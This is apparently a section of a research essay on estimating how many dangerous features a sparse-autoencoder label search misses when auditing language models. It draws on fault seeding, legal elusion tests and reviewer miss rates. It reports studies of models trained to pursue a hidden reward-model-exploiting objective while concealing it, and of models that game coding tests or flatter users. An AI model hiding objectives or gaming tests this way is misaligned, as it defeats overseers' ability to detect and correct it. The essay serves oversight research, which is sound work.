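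Karvonen and colleagues needed games with known board positions to find which features matched which properties, and an auditor has nothing comparable for a danger that nobody has described. They did not test a label search. The squares of a board come up in every game, so the result is little evidence about rare concepts. The researchers also warn that the results may not carry over to other subjects, and acknowledge that they chose the properties themselves.

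Results from ordinary language models have been less favourable. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarises two large evaluations. In one, a classifier trained on the features of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary did no better than one trained directly on the model's activity, across 113 tasks such as recognising the names of basketball players. In the other, which used 500 concepts and Gemma 2 2B, four simpler methods detected concepts better than the dictionary did. As Peng and colleagues point out, a dictionary's approximation contains less information than the original activity, so it would be surprising if the dictionary did better. But both evaluations compare accuracy, and a feature can be less accurate than a classifier trained on the activity and still be good enough for a search to find.

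They argue that these failures all involve concepts specified beforehand, and that dictionaries are much better at discovering concepts nobody had specified. When a model wrote a rhyming couplet, for example, researchers didn't need to guess the rhyme in advance to find a feature for "rabbit" active before the model began the line ending in that word. An audit is partly a discovery task, because an auditor looking for "anything that involves deceiving an overseer" hasn't named a particular concept.

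Peng and colleagues say that unreliable features do less harm in discovery because researchers can check each concept after finding it. This is a good reason to run a label search, but these checks only remove false discoveries and don't show how many concepts the search missed. A search that makes a hundred useful discoveries could still have missed any number of others.

The objection is weaker if the auditor makes a claim only about the dictionary. Concepts without a feature are then outside the claim, and it no longer matters whether the dictionary divides up the world as people do. In that case, the controls should come from the dictionary. One person draws features at random and describes what each responds to, using only the passages that activate it. Another person turns those descriptions into queries for the label search. This tests the labels and the search on concepts that the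 dictionary has, including ones nobody would have thought to list. Nearly all of these concepts will be harmless, though, so the auditor still has to argue that dangerous features are no harder to find than harmless ones.

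## Tests with planted features

Most positive controls are harmless features, because nobody has a list of the dangerous concepts that a model already contains. An auditor can create a dangerous target, called a *planted feature*, for example by training a copy of the model to falsify its logs, and then check whether the label search finds it. The auditor knows what was planted, but a planted feature may not be as hard to find as a dangerous feature that arose naturally.

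### Three ways to plant a target

Researchers can build a small model from scratch and choose all of its features. Because they know each feature's direction, they can check whether a dictionary has a matching feature and whether that feature is active when it should be. Models this small usually process invented numbers instead of text, which leaves no passages to label and no labels to search, so the test covers only the dictionary.

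An auditor can instead train a concept or behaviour into a copy of a real model and repeat the whole audit on the copy, from recording its activity to reviewing the search results. This can reveal a loss at any stage, but it is expensive and usually provides only one target. Training a new dictionary on the copy tests the audit's procedure, but not the dictionary that the real audit searched. If the auditor reuses that dictionary, the test shows whether it captures a danger that the model acquired after the dictionary was trained.

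The easiest features to plant are those already in the dictionary whose meaning someone has established without relying on their labels, either by reading the passages that activate them or by changing their activity and observing the model's output. The auditor deletes their labels, has the labelling model write new ones under the usual settings, and runs the search again. This test can put hundreds of features through labelling, search and review, but it can't reveal a concept that has no feature in the dictionary.

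Features that a label search has already found, such as the 40 in the hypothetical audit, are still biased targets after relabelling, but a poor result on them would be informative. If the search returned only 34 of the 40 after relabelling, it would have missed 15% of them because of differences between labelling runs. There would be little reason to expect it to do better on features it had never found.

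### Hiding the plants from the people who design the search

The people who write the labelling instructions and queries and set the cut-offs should not know what the planted features are. A designer who knows that one plant concerns falsified logs might add "logs" to the queries, use log falsification as an example in the labelling instructions, or set the cut-off just below that feature's score. The search would then find the plant without getting any better at finding other dangerous features, such as one for misreporting test results. This can happen even when the designer is acting in good faith, because a plant resembles the real dangers and a change that helps to find it looks like a real improvement.

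In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models with implanted behaviours. They set aside 12 models, covering six of the 14 behaviours, for developing the tools. However, their results include those six behaviours, and their main example of sparse autoencoders helping comes from one of the 12 development models. An AI agent investigating that model discovered its bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without the autoencoder and in 8 of 16 with it. The improvement may be real, but a similar result on a model not used in development would be better evidence.

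### The estimate from software testing

Software testers have used planted errors for decades. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) traces the method to Harlan Mills, who described it in 1972. One member of a testing team adds errors to a program and another looks for errors. The share of added errors the second person finds indicates how many real errors remain.

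If the testers find v of S planted errors, along with n real ones, the estimate is

total number of real errors ≈ n × S/v

Suppose an auditor plants 50 features and the search finds 45 of them, together with 40 real dangerous features. The estimated total of real dangerous features is 40 × 50/45, or about 44, so the search missed about four. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) gives an example in which testers who don't know about the planting find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. The estimated total is 300 real faults, which leaves 81 still to be found.

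Four missed features is the best estimate, but the true number could be much higher because of chance. Under the binomial bound, with the 5% error allowance split between the test and the search, finding 45 of the 50 planted features implies a recall of at least 78%, and the search could have missed as many as 20 dangerous features.

Another calculation applies if the testers keep going until they have found every plant. For that case, *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives the confidence in a claim that the program contains k real errors, when the testers have found no more than k, as

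S/(S + k + 1)

An auditor could add planted features to a ranked list and have reviewers read from the top until they reach the last plant. If there is one real dangerous feature and it is as easy to find as the plants, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order among them, so the chance that it comes after all S plants is 1/(S + 1). With 19 plants, that chance is 5%, so reviewers who find all 19 and no real dangerous feature can be 95% confident that there is none.

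The more real features the reviewers find, the less confident they can be that none remain. If they have found 40 by the time they reach the last of 50 plants, their confidence that there is no forty-first is only 50/91, or 55%. Raising it to 95% would take 779 plants. Following the rule could also require a lot of reading, since a single plant with a bad label might force them to read half the dictionary.

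Both formulas assume that plants and real errors are equally easy to find. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls the assumptions behind the estimate troubling and warns against trusting it too much. It says the estimate is still better than a guess, and suggests using several estimates derived in different ways.

### A small model with known features

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy model to compress 32 invented features into eight dimensions. Each feature was absent from 95% of the inputs, and some mattered more than others in training. The model dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well, which gave Bal 22 targets with known directions.

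Bal then compared two dictionaries of 128 features, a good one that allowed four features to be active at once and a deliberately poor one that allowed 13. For each target, Bal took the dictionary feature closest in direction. Researchers commonly count a target as recovered if the cosine similarity between the two is high enough, and Bal set the threshold at 0.90. But a feature can point in the right direction and still be inactive when its concept appears, so Bal also presented 500 inputs containing only the target and checked whether the matched feature was ever active.

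In the poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched features never were. In the good dictionary, 2 of the 22 never were, although both had a similarity above 0.9999.

The abstract describes the 17 as features that had passed the 0.90 standard, but the paper identifies only one above it, at 0.92. In an earlier comparison, dictionaries with the poor one's settings also recovered just 11% of the targets on average, which would be two or three of the 22. Most of the 17 therefore seem to be cases in which the dictionary had no good match, and they would have failed the usual standard. The good dictionary had only two failures, but they are harder to dismiss because no check of direction alone would have caught them.

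The numbers also changed when Bal retrained both dictionaries with settings that make the results repeatable:

| | Good dictionary | Poor dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| First run, closest features never active | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Second run, targets that passed the 0.90 standard | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Second run, never active among those that passed | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |

On a Windows computer, the last figure for the poor dictionary was 4 of 19. The tests used 22 targets, one toy model and one dictionary of each type per run, so the results show that such failures happen but can't establish how often.

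The cause of the failures is more useful to an auditor than the rates. The toy model had stored some pairs of targets as opposite ends of one direction, and the dictionary learned a single feature for each pair. Since a feature's activity can't be negative, that feature responded to only one of the two targets. For example, one feature was active on every input containing target 1 and on none containing target 8, although its direction matched target 8 with a similarity of 0.9997. This kind of pairing accounts for all five failures in the second run. Unlike absorption, it can happen to unrelated concepts. Better training doesn't prevent it, because the dictionary accurately reproduces how the model stores the pair.

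In a language model, the label for such a feature would come from passages about one concept, so a label search could not find the other concept, which could still affect the model's behaviour. When Bal forced the shared feature to a negative value, target 8 appeared strongly in the toy model's output.

Bal also tried the method on a published dictionary for one layer of GPT-2, using 83 known concepts, such as beekeeping and glassblowing, instead of planted features. Bal wrote eight prompts with each concept and eight without, estimated the concept's direction from the difference, and lowered the standard to 0.5 because the estimates were rough. Only 7 of the 83 concepts passed, and one of those seven had a matched feature that was never active, a rate of 14% (exact 95% interval 0.4% to 58%).

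The 76 concepts that didn't pass may have failed as much because their directions were roughly estimated as because the dictionary had gaps. One dictionary feature was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, and Bal could not tell whether it represented something they share. Neither experiment involved labels, so they tested only whether a dictionary has a working feature for a label search to find.

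### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested human auditors on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group gave the model a hidden objective, and four teams who knew nothing about the objective tried to find it.

The objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. The researchers first trained the model on about 520,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional Oxford study that had found 52 biases in reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and to keep its reasons secret. The model also began exploiting the other five more often, which suggests that it had learned the general objective, not only the 47 habits.

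| Team | Access | Found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | No | Over 70 |

No team succeeded by searching labels. A researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features that were most active at the full stop. After inspecting almost 200, the researcher found one that responded to text about reward model biases. The passages that activated it included the synthetic documents.

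Team 2 started from the model's odd behaviour and found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject. The team then looked at other features with similar directions, and one of these led it to tags that the organisers had accidentally left in the training data. The team used the tags to get the model to reveal more of its habits, then wrote a prompt listing those habits. The eighth most active feature on that prompt concerned reward model biases. Team 3 had the model continue sentences about what it should avoid mentioning, then searched the training data for terms from its answers.

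Before the game, one participant built a tool that came closest to a label search. It grouped features with similar directions, used a language model to label each group, and used an AI assistant to flag groups that might relate to concerning behaviour. The tool had worked on other models with implanted behaviours, but it didn't contribute to the winning paths that Marks and colleagues describe. The game therefore doesn't provide an estimate of a label search's recall.

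The result of three successes in four attempts is also less precise than it sounds. The organisers had planned one team with access to autoencoders, but they split it in two after one member solved the problem in 90 minutes, before most colleagues in California were awake. Without the split, the result would have been two out of three. Before the game, a tester with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 had spent nine hours on an early version of the model without finding the objective.

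Marks and colleagues later found that Team 1 might not have needed the autoencoder. They used a small separate model to search the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, and one of the synthetic documents ranked twentieth. That search didn't use the audited model, so the successful feature may have been detecting text about AI behaviour rather than revealing something hidden in the model.

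Other tests favoured the autoencoder. On a transcript in which the model put chocolate in an omelette, features about reward model biases ranked among the 20 most active. Searching the data for similar transcripts usually failed. Two such features were active on over 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn. But the researchers ran these tests after the game, when they knew the answer, and they acknowledge that an auditor who didn't might not have thought of the same queries.

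### The same objective in an open model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained the same objective into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using the original synthetic documents. In the auditing game, the dictionaries were trained on text that included those documents. The replication used a published dictionary trained on ordinary conversations with the unmodified model, so it tested whether a dictionary made for the original model could capture an objective added later.

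The researchers examined the 20 features that were most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One was active on the synthetic documents and also when the model exploited many different biases, for example by quoting a country's population for no reason, recommending films or telling users to vote. The old dictionary therefore had a feature related to the hidden objective.

A label search would probably have missed this feature. In the original model, it responded mainly to chemistry terms and other technical text, and to some material about machine learning. A label based on those passages would have been accurate but would not have indicated a hidden objective. If a developer trains a model further but keeps its old labels, some may no longer describe what their features do. Writing new labels from the modified model's conversations would help, provided those conversations contained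 the behaviour.

The researchers did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether this feature would have led a team to the objective. They also chose the feature knowing what they were looking for. It is a good example of how a label can fail after further training, but one feature isn't enough to estimate how common such failures are.

### Why many searches can be a single trial

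If 100 teams audited the model from the game and all of them found the objective, that would be strong evidence that teams like these find this particular objective, but almost no evidence about whether they would find a different one. Estimating recall over dangerous features requires a sample of features, and this sample contains only one. Under the binomial bound, finding one target out of one shows only that recall is at least 5%.

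AuditBench has more targets but fewer than its size suggests. Its 14 behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations. The researchers trained each into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gives 56 models, and ran an investigating agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. That is 896 runs per tool. If a tool succeeded in every run, the bound on its recall would depend on what counts as a trial:

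| What the auditor counts | Number | Lower bound on recall after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 896 | 99.7% |
| Models | 56 | 94.8% |
| Behaviours | 14 | 80.7% |
| Behaviours not used to develop the tools | 8 | 68.8% |

The last row is the appropriate one for a claim about new behaviours. Repeated runs are a poor substitute for testing more behaviours, because the success rate varies greatly from one behaviour to another. Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. We would learn almost nothing about the other behaviours by running the agent another 1,000 times on the animal welfare models.

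An auditor can get more trials from one training run by planting many unrelated concepts in the same model. The 52 biases in the auditing game wouldn't count as 52 trials, because a team that discovered the fictional study could ask the model for the full list. Even unrelated concepts would share a training run and a dictionary, so a fault in either could affect all of them. The auditor would need to spread the concepts over several models to find out how much the results vary between models.

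The AuditBench tool based on sparse autoencoders ran 50 general prompts through the model and showed the agent descriptions of the most active features, leaving out tokens where the features had no common theme. It didn't search a dictionary's labels either. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it helped little overall. One model had learned to pass impossible coding tests by writing in the expected answers. The tool gave the agent a relevant description, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A human reviewer could also read a relevant description and still miss a dangerous feature.

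The agent in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and stronger agents may make better use of the same evidence.

### Whether plants are easier to find than natural features

Training may make a planted feature unusually strong or distinct. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model on one narrow subject changes a small, readable part of its internal activity. In an ordinary model, a dangerous tendency might develop gradually from many sources and leave a less distinct trace.

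Several aspects of the auditing game could have made its target easier to find. The synthetic documents stated the objective outright, which real training data might never do. They made up one part in 10,000 of the main text used to train the dictionaries. If even one token in 50 of those documents evoked reward model biases, the concept would have occurred about once in 500,000 tokens. At that frequency, the relation found in Claude 3 Sonnet implies that a dictionary with a million live features would more likely than not have a feature for the concept. Many real dangers could be much rarer. The organisers had also packed the documents together, so anyone who found one immediately had several.

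The planting method also affects the result. AuditBench trained some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. It also used a weaker and a stronger form of training against confession. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker form, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger form. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, but an auditor who tested only the first group would have reported more than twice the success rate of one who tested only the second.

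Software testing has had a similar problem. According to Aurigemma and Panko, people tend to plant errors that are simple to define, and past estimates based on planted errors worked for the remaining easy errors but not for the hard ones. They describe an earlier experiment in which the best of four spreadsheet-checking tools caught 84% of 17 planted errors. When they tested two other tools on 97 errors that students had made naturally, the tools were almost useless. The two experiments used different tools and spreadsheets, so the planting may not explain the whole gap.

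But Aurigemma and Panko also found that people who inspected the students' spreadsheets caught natural errors about as often as people in earlier experiments had caught planted ones. Planted errors may therefore be a fair test of a careful reader but can mislead when used on an automatic tool, which can do well simply because it checks for that type of error. A label search relies mostly on automatic tools, so the result for the spreadsheet tools is probably the closer comparison.

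Plants can also be harder to find than natural features. The models in the auditing game and AuditBench had extra training to conceal their behaviour, unlike an ordinary model with an undesirable habit. That training mainly makes questioning less effective, and it may do less to hide a feature from someone who reads the model's internal activity. Yet in AuditBench, the white-box tools, which use that activity, did slightly worse than ordinary conversation on the models with the stronger training against confession. Some natural dangerous features should also be easy to find. Violence and fraud are common in ordinary text, so a dictionary is likely to have features for them and a labelling model is likely to recognise them.

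The auditor therefore can't assume that recall on plants is a lower or upper limit on recall for natural features. The auditor can learn more by varying the strength of the plants. AuditBench used 40,000 documents for each behaviour it trained this way. An auditor could train copies of a model on 40,000, 4,000 and 400 documents, confirm that each copy still shows the behaviour, and run the same search on all of them. If the search finds the strong plants but misses the weak ones, the auditor should not use the high recall on strong plants to bound the number of missed features without evidence that natural dangerous features are just as strong.

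## Reviewing a random sample of the features the search passed over

Known concepts and planted features are substitutes for the dangerous features an auditor cares about, and they may be easier to find. A random sample of the passed-over features avoids that problem, because any dangerous feature in it is one the search missed. The auditor also doesn't have to allow separately for luck in the search, since the sample is drawn from the features this particular search passed over. But dangerous features are probably so rare that a sample of any ordinary size will contain none.

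### How lawyers test a discard pile

Lawyers have a similar task when a court orders their client to hand over every document relevant to a case. They use keywords or software to narrow the collection, then read what comes back. They can miss far more than they think. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, which may have reassured them.

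In an *elusion test*, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents. The share that turns out to be relevant, the *elusion rate*, estimates the share in the whole pile. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in which reviewers read 383 of 100,000 discarded documents and find 5 relevant ones. The 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.4% to 3%, so between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents probably remain.

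Whether that is a good result depends on how many the lawyers had already found. With the same sample, recall is between 91% and 99% if they had found 30,000, but between 57% and 91% if they had found 4,000.

The lawyers should therefore choose the sample size based on the recall they want to show. If they have found 4,000 relevant documents and want to show recall of at least 75%, at most 1,333 can remain, or 1.33% of the pile. ACEDS calculates that a sample of 1,078 documents is enough to show that the elusion rate is below 1.33%, if no more than 7 of them are relevant. If reviewers find 3 relevant documents in the sample, between 60 and 810 probably remain in the pile, which would put recall between 83% and 99%.

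### The same test in the invented audit

The invented audit found 40 dangerous features and passed over 9,995,000. If reviewers examine a random 3,000 of those passed over and find none dangerous, the elusion rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000), or about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But 0.1% of 9,995,000 is about 10,000 features, so the auditor has shown only that recall exceeds about 0.4%. If recall were 10%, the search would have missed 360 dangerous features, and a random sample of 3,000 would still include none of them about 90% of the time.

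Grossman and Cormack illustrate the problem with a survey that asks 2,400 Canadians whether they received a cancer diagnosis that day. Probably none did, in which case the survey supports an upper limit of 57,000 diagnoses a day across the country, when the real figure is about 617. They conclude that sampling can't give a reasonable estimate of a very small percentage. Lawyers have often used samples of about this size anyway, which Yang and colleagues trace to the fact that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. In the invented audit, that margin is 200,000 features.

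A much larger sample does better, partly because reviewers never examine the same feature twice and so begin to use up the pile. If m dangerous features remain and reviewers examine a share f of the pile, the chance that they see none of them is about (1 − f)^m. To claim that the search missed at most k, the auditor needs this chance to be no more than 5% when k + 1 remain, which gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/(k + 1))

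The hours below assume 0.8 minutes per feature, roughly what the experts in the DECODE study took.

| Claim at 95% confidence, if the sample is clean | Recall is at least | Share of the pile to review | Reviews | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None missed | 100% | 95% | 9.5 million | 127,000 |
| At most 2 missed | 95% | 63% | 6.3 million | 84,000 |
| At most 10 missed | 80% | 24% | 2.4 million | 32,000 |
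| At most 40 missed | 50% | 7% | 704,000 | 9,400 |
| At most 360 missed | 10% | 0.8% | 83,000 | 1,100 |
| At most about 10,000 missed | 0.4% | 0.03% | 3,000 | 40 |

Kim and colleagues paid their experts $70 an hour. At that rate, 84,000 hours of review would cost about $5.9 million, and the work would take 47 people a year. A large developer could pay this for one dictionary, though it might struggle to hire that many people who can read features competently. The 84,000-hour estimate is also optimistic. Kim and colleagues spent about eight hours, or two minutes per feature, when they judged 233 features more carefully to build their reference set. At that pace, reviewing 63% of the pile would take about 217,000 hours.

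Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no procedure can get the same guarantee with fewer reviews than a plain random sample, except by a constant factor. Suppose the search passed over N features, none of them dangerous. Any valid procedure that can usually rule out m missed dangerous features in this case must review on the order of N/m features. This is true even if the procedure chooses each feature based on earlier results and also labels everything the search returned. A method that gives the same guarantee from far fewer reviews must therefore rely on an assumption, usually about where the dangerous features are.

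A small sample is still worth taking, because it can expose a bad search with only 40 hours of work. If even one of the 3,000 sampled features is dangerous, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the search missed at least 170 dangerous ones, and that its recall is therefore below 20%.

### Separate samples for different kinds of feature

The passed-over features are not all equally suspicious. Suppose that 50,000 of them are near-misses, whose labels scored just below the search's cut-off. Another 5,445,000 have usable labels with lower scores, and 4,500,000 have no usable label. (The last figure is in line with the DECODE experts' finding that 43% to 46% of features had no coherent pattern.)

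Reviewers could examine every near-miss in about 670 hours. If many of the misses are due to the cut-off, this is an efficient way to find them, and it needs no new assumption. It also gives the auditor the features themselves, which is more useful than an estimate of their number. But a bound on what the search missed also has to cover the other 9,945,000 features.

Dividing a sample unevenly between those two groups can make the bound worse. If reviewers find no dangerous features in either sample, the bound depends on the group they sampled more thinly, since all the missed features could be in it. With 2,000 reviews of features with usable labels and 1,000 of features without them, the upper bound is about 13,500 missed features, compared with 10,000 for an even sample of the same size. To justify the uneven split, the auditor has to assume that dangerous features are less common in the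 thinly sampled group.

The strongest version of that assumption, that a feature without a usable label can't be dangerous, is hard to defend. It would exclude 4.5 million features, and showing that at most 2 of the remaining labelled ones were missed would take about 46,000 hours instead of 84,000. But a feature's danger may lie in its effect on the model's output. Reviewing the passages that activate the feature would probably miss that too, so the unlabelled features need a separate review in which someone amplifies each one and reads what the model writes.

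Grossman and Cormack also recommend targeted searches of the discard pile when relevant items are rare and reviewers can guess what the hard ones look like. They compare this to accountants picking out suspicious entries. For the log-tampering feature, an auditor might read every passed-over feature whose label mentions logs, permissions or monitoring, even if the label doesn't mention deception. This may well find more than a random sample would, but it can't support a bound on how many dangerous features were missed, because the auditor didn't choose the features at random.

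### Sampling likely features more often

An auditor can also make some features more likely to be reviewed, for example those that a model scored as more suspicious. To correct for this, the auditor counts each dangerous feature found as one divided by its chance of selection. A feature with a 10% chance counts as ten, and one with a 0.1% chance counts as a thousand.

Suppose the search missed 60 dangerous features, 50 of them among the 100,000 most suspicious features and 10 among the other 9,895,000. The auditor reviews each feature in the first group with 10% probability and each in the second with 0.1% probability. This takes about 19,900 reviews, or 265 hours. Reviewers will find about five dangerous features in the first group, which gives an estimate of about 50 missed features. If every feature had the same chance of being reviewed, a sample of this size would include no dangerous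 features 89% of the time.

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, even if the suspicion scores are poor. In this example, though, reviewers find none of the 10 features in the second group about 99% of the time, and the estimate leaves them out. About 1% of the time they find one, and the estimate rises by 1,000. An auditor who runs the procedure once will almost certainly get a figure near 50 with a modest margin of error, and won't be able to tell from the sample that the margin is too small.

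Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, developed a method of this kind for documents. A model ranks the documents, and those ranked lower are less likely to be selected for review. After each batch, they retrain the model on the reviewers' judgments and update their estimate of how many relevant documents exist, along with its uncertainty. This design works well when the ranking is good. In a label search, the worrying features are the ones with misleading labels. If the suspicion scores come from the labels, a feature labeled "commands for clearing log files on Linux servers" will rank near the bottom. Scores based on the passages that activate a feature, or on the feature's effects, would help more because they would be less likely to be wrong about the same features as the labels.

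### When to stop reviewing

If reviewers stop as soon as the estimated recall reaches their goal, they tend to stop when the estimate happens to be too high. Lewis and colleagues show this with a collection in which every document is relevant and the goal is to find half of them. The lawyers mark 10 documents at random and stop when the review reaches the fifth of these. The estimated recall is then exactly 50%, but the true recall averages about 45%.

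A common variant is to sample the items the search passed over, add any relevant ones to the software's training data, and repeat until a sample contains none. If a search missed 361 dangerous features, and each sample of 83,000 has a 5% chance of containing none of them, finding two or three at a time hardly changes that chance. The chance that at least one of five samples contains none is about 23%. An auditor who reported only the last sample, which contained none, would claim 95% confidence that the search had missed no more than 360.

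Lewis and colleagues' own rule avoids the bias by fixing the stopping point in advance. Before the review, someone draws a random sample of relevant documents and hides it from the reviewers. The reviewers then work through the collection until they have found a set number of the hidden documents. To show a recall of at least 80% with 95% confidence, they need to find 45 of 50, 92 of 106 or 380 of 457. Larger samples take more work to collect but let the review stop sooner. In one simulated review, the worst of 100 trials took 14 times more work with 14 hidden documents than with 30. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticizes such rules for certifying recall without considering the work needed to reach it.

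The hidden sample would be hard for an auditor to collect. For a recall target of 80%, it must contain at least 14 dangerous features drawn at random from the dictionary. If the dictionary contains 60 dangerous features, reviewers would have to examine about 2.3 million features to find 14, which would take about 31,000 hours. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023), in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, raise the same objection for document review, where relevant items are far more common than dangerous features are here. The auditor could hide planted features instead, but the guarantee would then again depend on whether planted features are as easy to find as real ones.

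Even with a hidden sample, the review can be long. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, compared stopping rules on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests. Stopping after finding three hidden studies required reading 51% of the collection on average, and stopping after five required reading 67%. They propose giving up the recall target and stopping once the answer to the medical question seems settled. One of their rules required reading between 15% and 26% of the collection and found less than half of the relevant studies, but the conclusion matched that of the full evidence at least 92% of the time. This approach works for an average, which one more study seldom changes much, but not for the claim that a model has no other dangerous features, which a single feature can refute.

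### Reviewers who miss what they see

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every dangerous feature they examine. Veterinary scientists have the same problem when they try to show that a herd is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that certainty would require a perfect test of every animal. With an imperfect test, the chance that a randomly chosen animal tests positive is

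p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

where p is the share of animals infected, Se (sensitivity) is the share of infected animals that test positive, and Sp (specificity) is the share of healthy ones that test negative. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* uses this formula in place of p in the usual binomial calculation. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a version for finite populations, which would suit a dictionary.

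A second look can clear most false alarms, which leaves p × Se. If reviewers recognise 80% of the dangerous features they examine, 3,000 reviews are equivalent to about 2,400 perfect ones, and the limit on missed features rises from about 10,000 to about 12,500. For larger samples, the auditor replaces f with 0.8f. Showing that the search missed at most 2 dangerous features then requires reviewing 79% of the pile instead of 63%. Reviewing each feature once can no longer show that the search missed none, because even if the whole pile is reviewed, a single missed feature would still have a 20% chance of going unrecognised. Two reviewers who err independently would together recognise 96% of the dangerous features they both examine, which is just enough to show that the search missed none if both review the same 99% of the pile.

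An estimate of 80% may be too high. Grossman and Cormack cite studies of document review in which people identified, on average, between 50% and 59% of the relevant documents they read, and they treat about 70% as the most to expect from one competent reviewer. Reviewers miss documents partly because relevance is a matter of judgment, and so is whether a feature is dangerous. The DECODE experts often disagreed even though they only had to decide whether labels fitted their features.

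A label can mislead a reviewer. One of those experts read the automatic explanation "missing" before reading the passages, found few matches for that idea and marked the feature as badly explained. The expert later saw that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". In an audit, a reviewer who has just read the label "commands for clearing log files" may see only maintenance in the passages. Hiding the label until the reviewer has judged the passages is safer.

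Reviewers can also wrongly reject features that the search returned, and a sample of the passed-over features won't reveal these mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an example with 250,000 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 750,000 they marked irrelevant and 4 million they never read. Sampling only the unread documents gives an estimated recall of 76%. Samples from the other two groups show that reviewers rejected about 300,000 relevant documents and accepted about 25,000 irrelevant ones, which lowers the estimate to 37%.

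That example is hypothetical, but ACEDS also reports real gaps. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion test estimated recall at 100%, while an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection estimated it at 64%. Judges in two large American cases have found elusion tests insufficient and ordered samples from all three groups. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

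In the invented audit, the search returned only 5,000 features, so a second team could fix this part by re-examining all 4,960 rejected ones in about 66 hours. Grossman and Cormack recommend shuffling the samples together and hiding where each item came from. Otherwise, reviewers may be quicker to call a feature harmless when they know the search passed over it.

### Why rare targets are easy to miss

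Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They report that miss rates in visual search experiments can rise from 10% to between 30% and 40% just because fewer images contain a target. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed about the same effect as novices. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. It also reports that untrained searchers miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten has a target.

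If rarity raised a feature reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 40%, 3,000 reviews would be equivalent to 1,800 perfect reviews instead of 2,700. The effect could be even worse. Most of the experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%. A passed-over feature might have a one in a million chance of being dangerous, so a reviewer could work for years without seeing a dangerous one.

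The effect may be smaller for feature reviews, though. Judging a feature from a page of passages is more like sorting things into categories than spotting a weapon in a suitcase. In some sorting experiments without feedback, people did the opposite and stretched the category as its members became rare. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after each image whether they were right strengthens the usual effect, and nobody can give an auditor's reviewers that feedback. They also found signs that small studies had reported unusually large effects, which may inflate the average. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for features, so an auditor shouldn't assume that rarity shifts reviewers' judgments in either direction.

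*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as particularly stubborn. Of seven remedies tested in one earlier experiment, the only one that helped was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right. It also produced more false alarms, which are a serious problem in a hospital but a minor one in an audit, where a second reviewer can clear them. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses in a study of 60 people to lapses of attention, which suggests that reviewers should work in short sessions.

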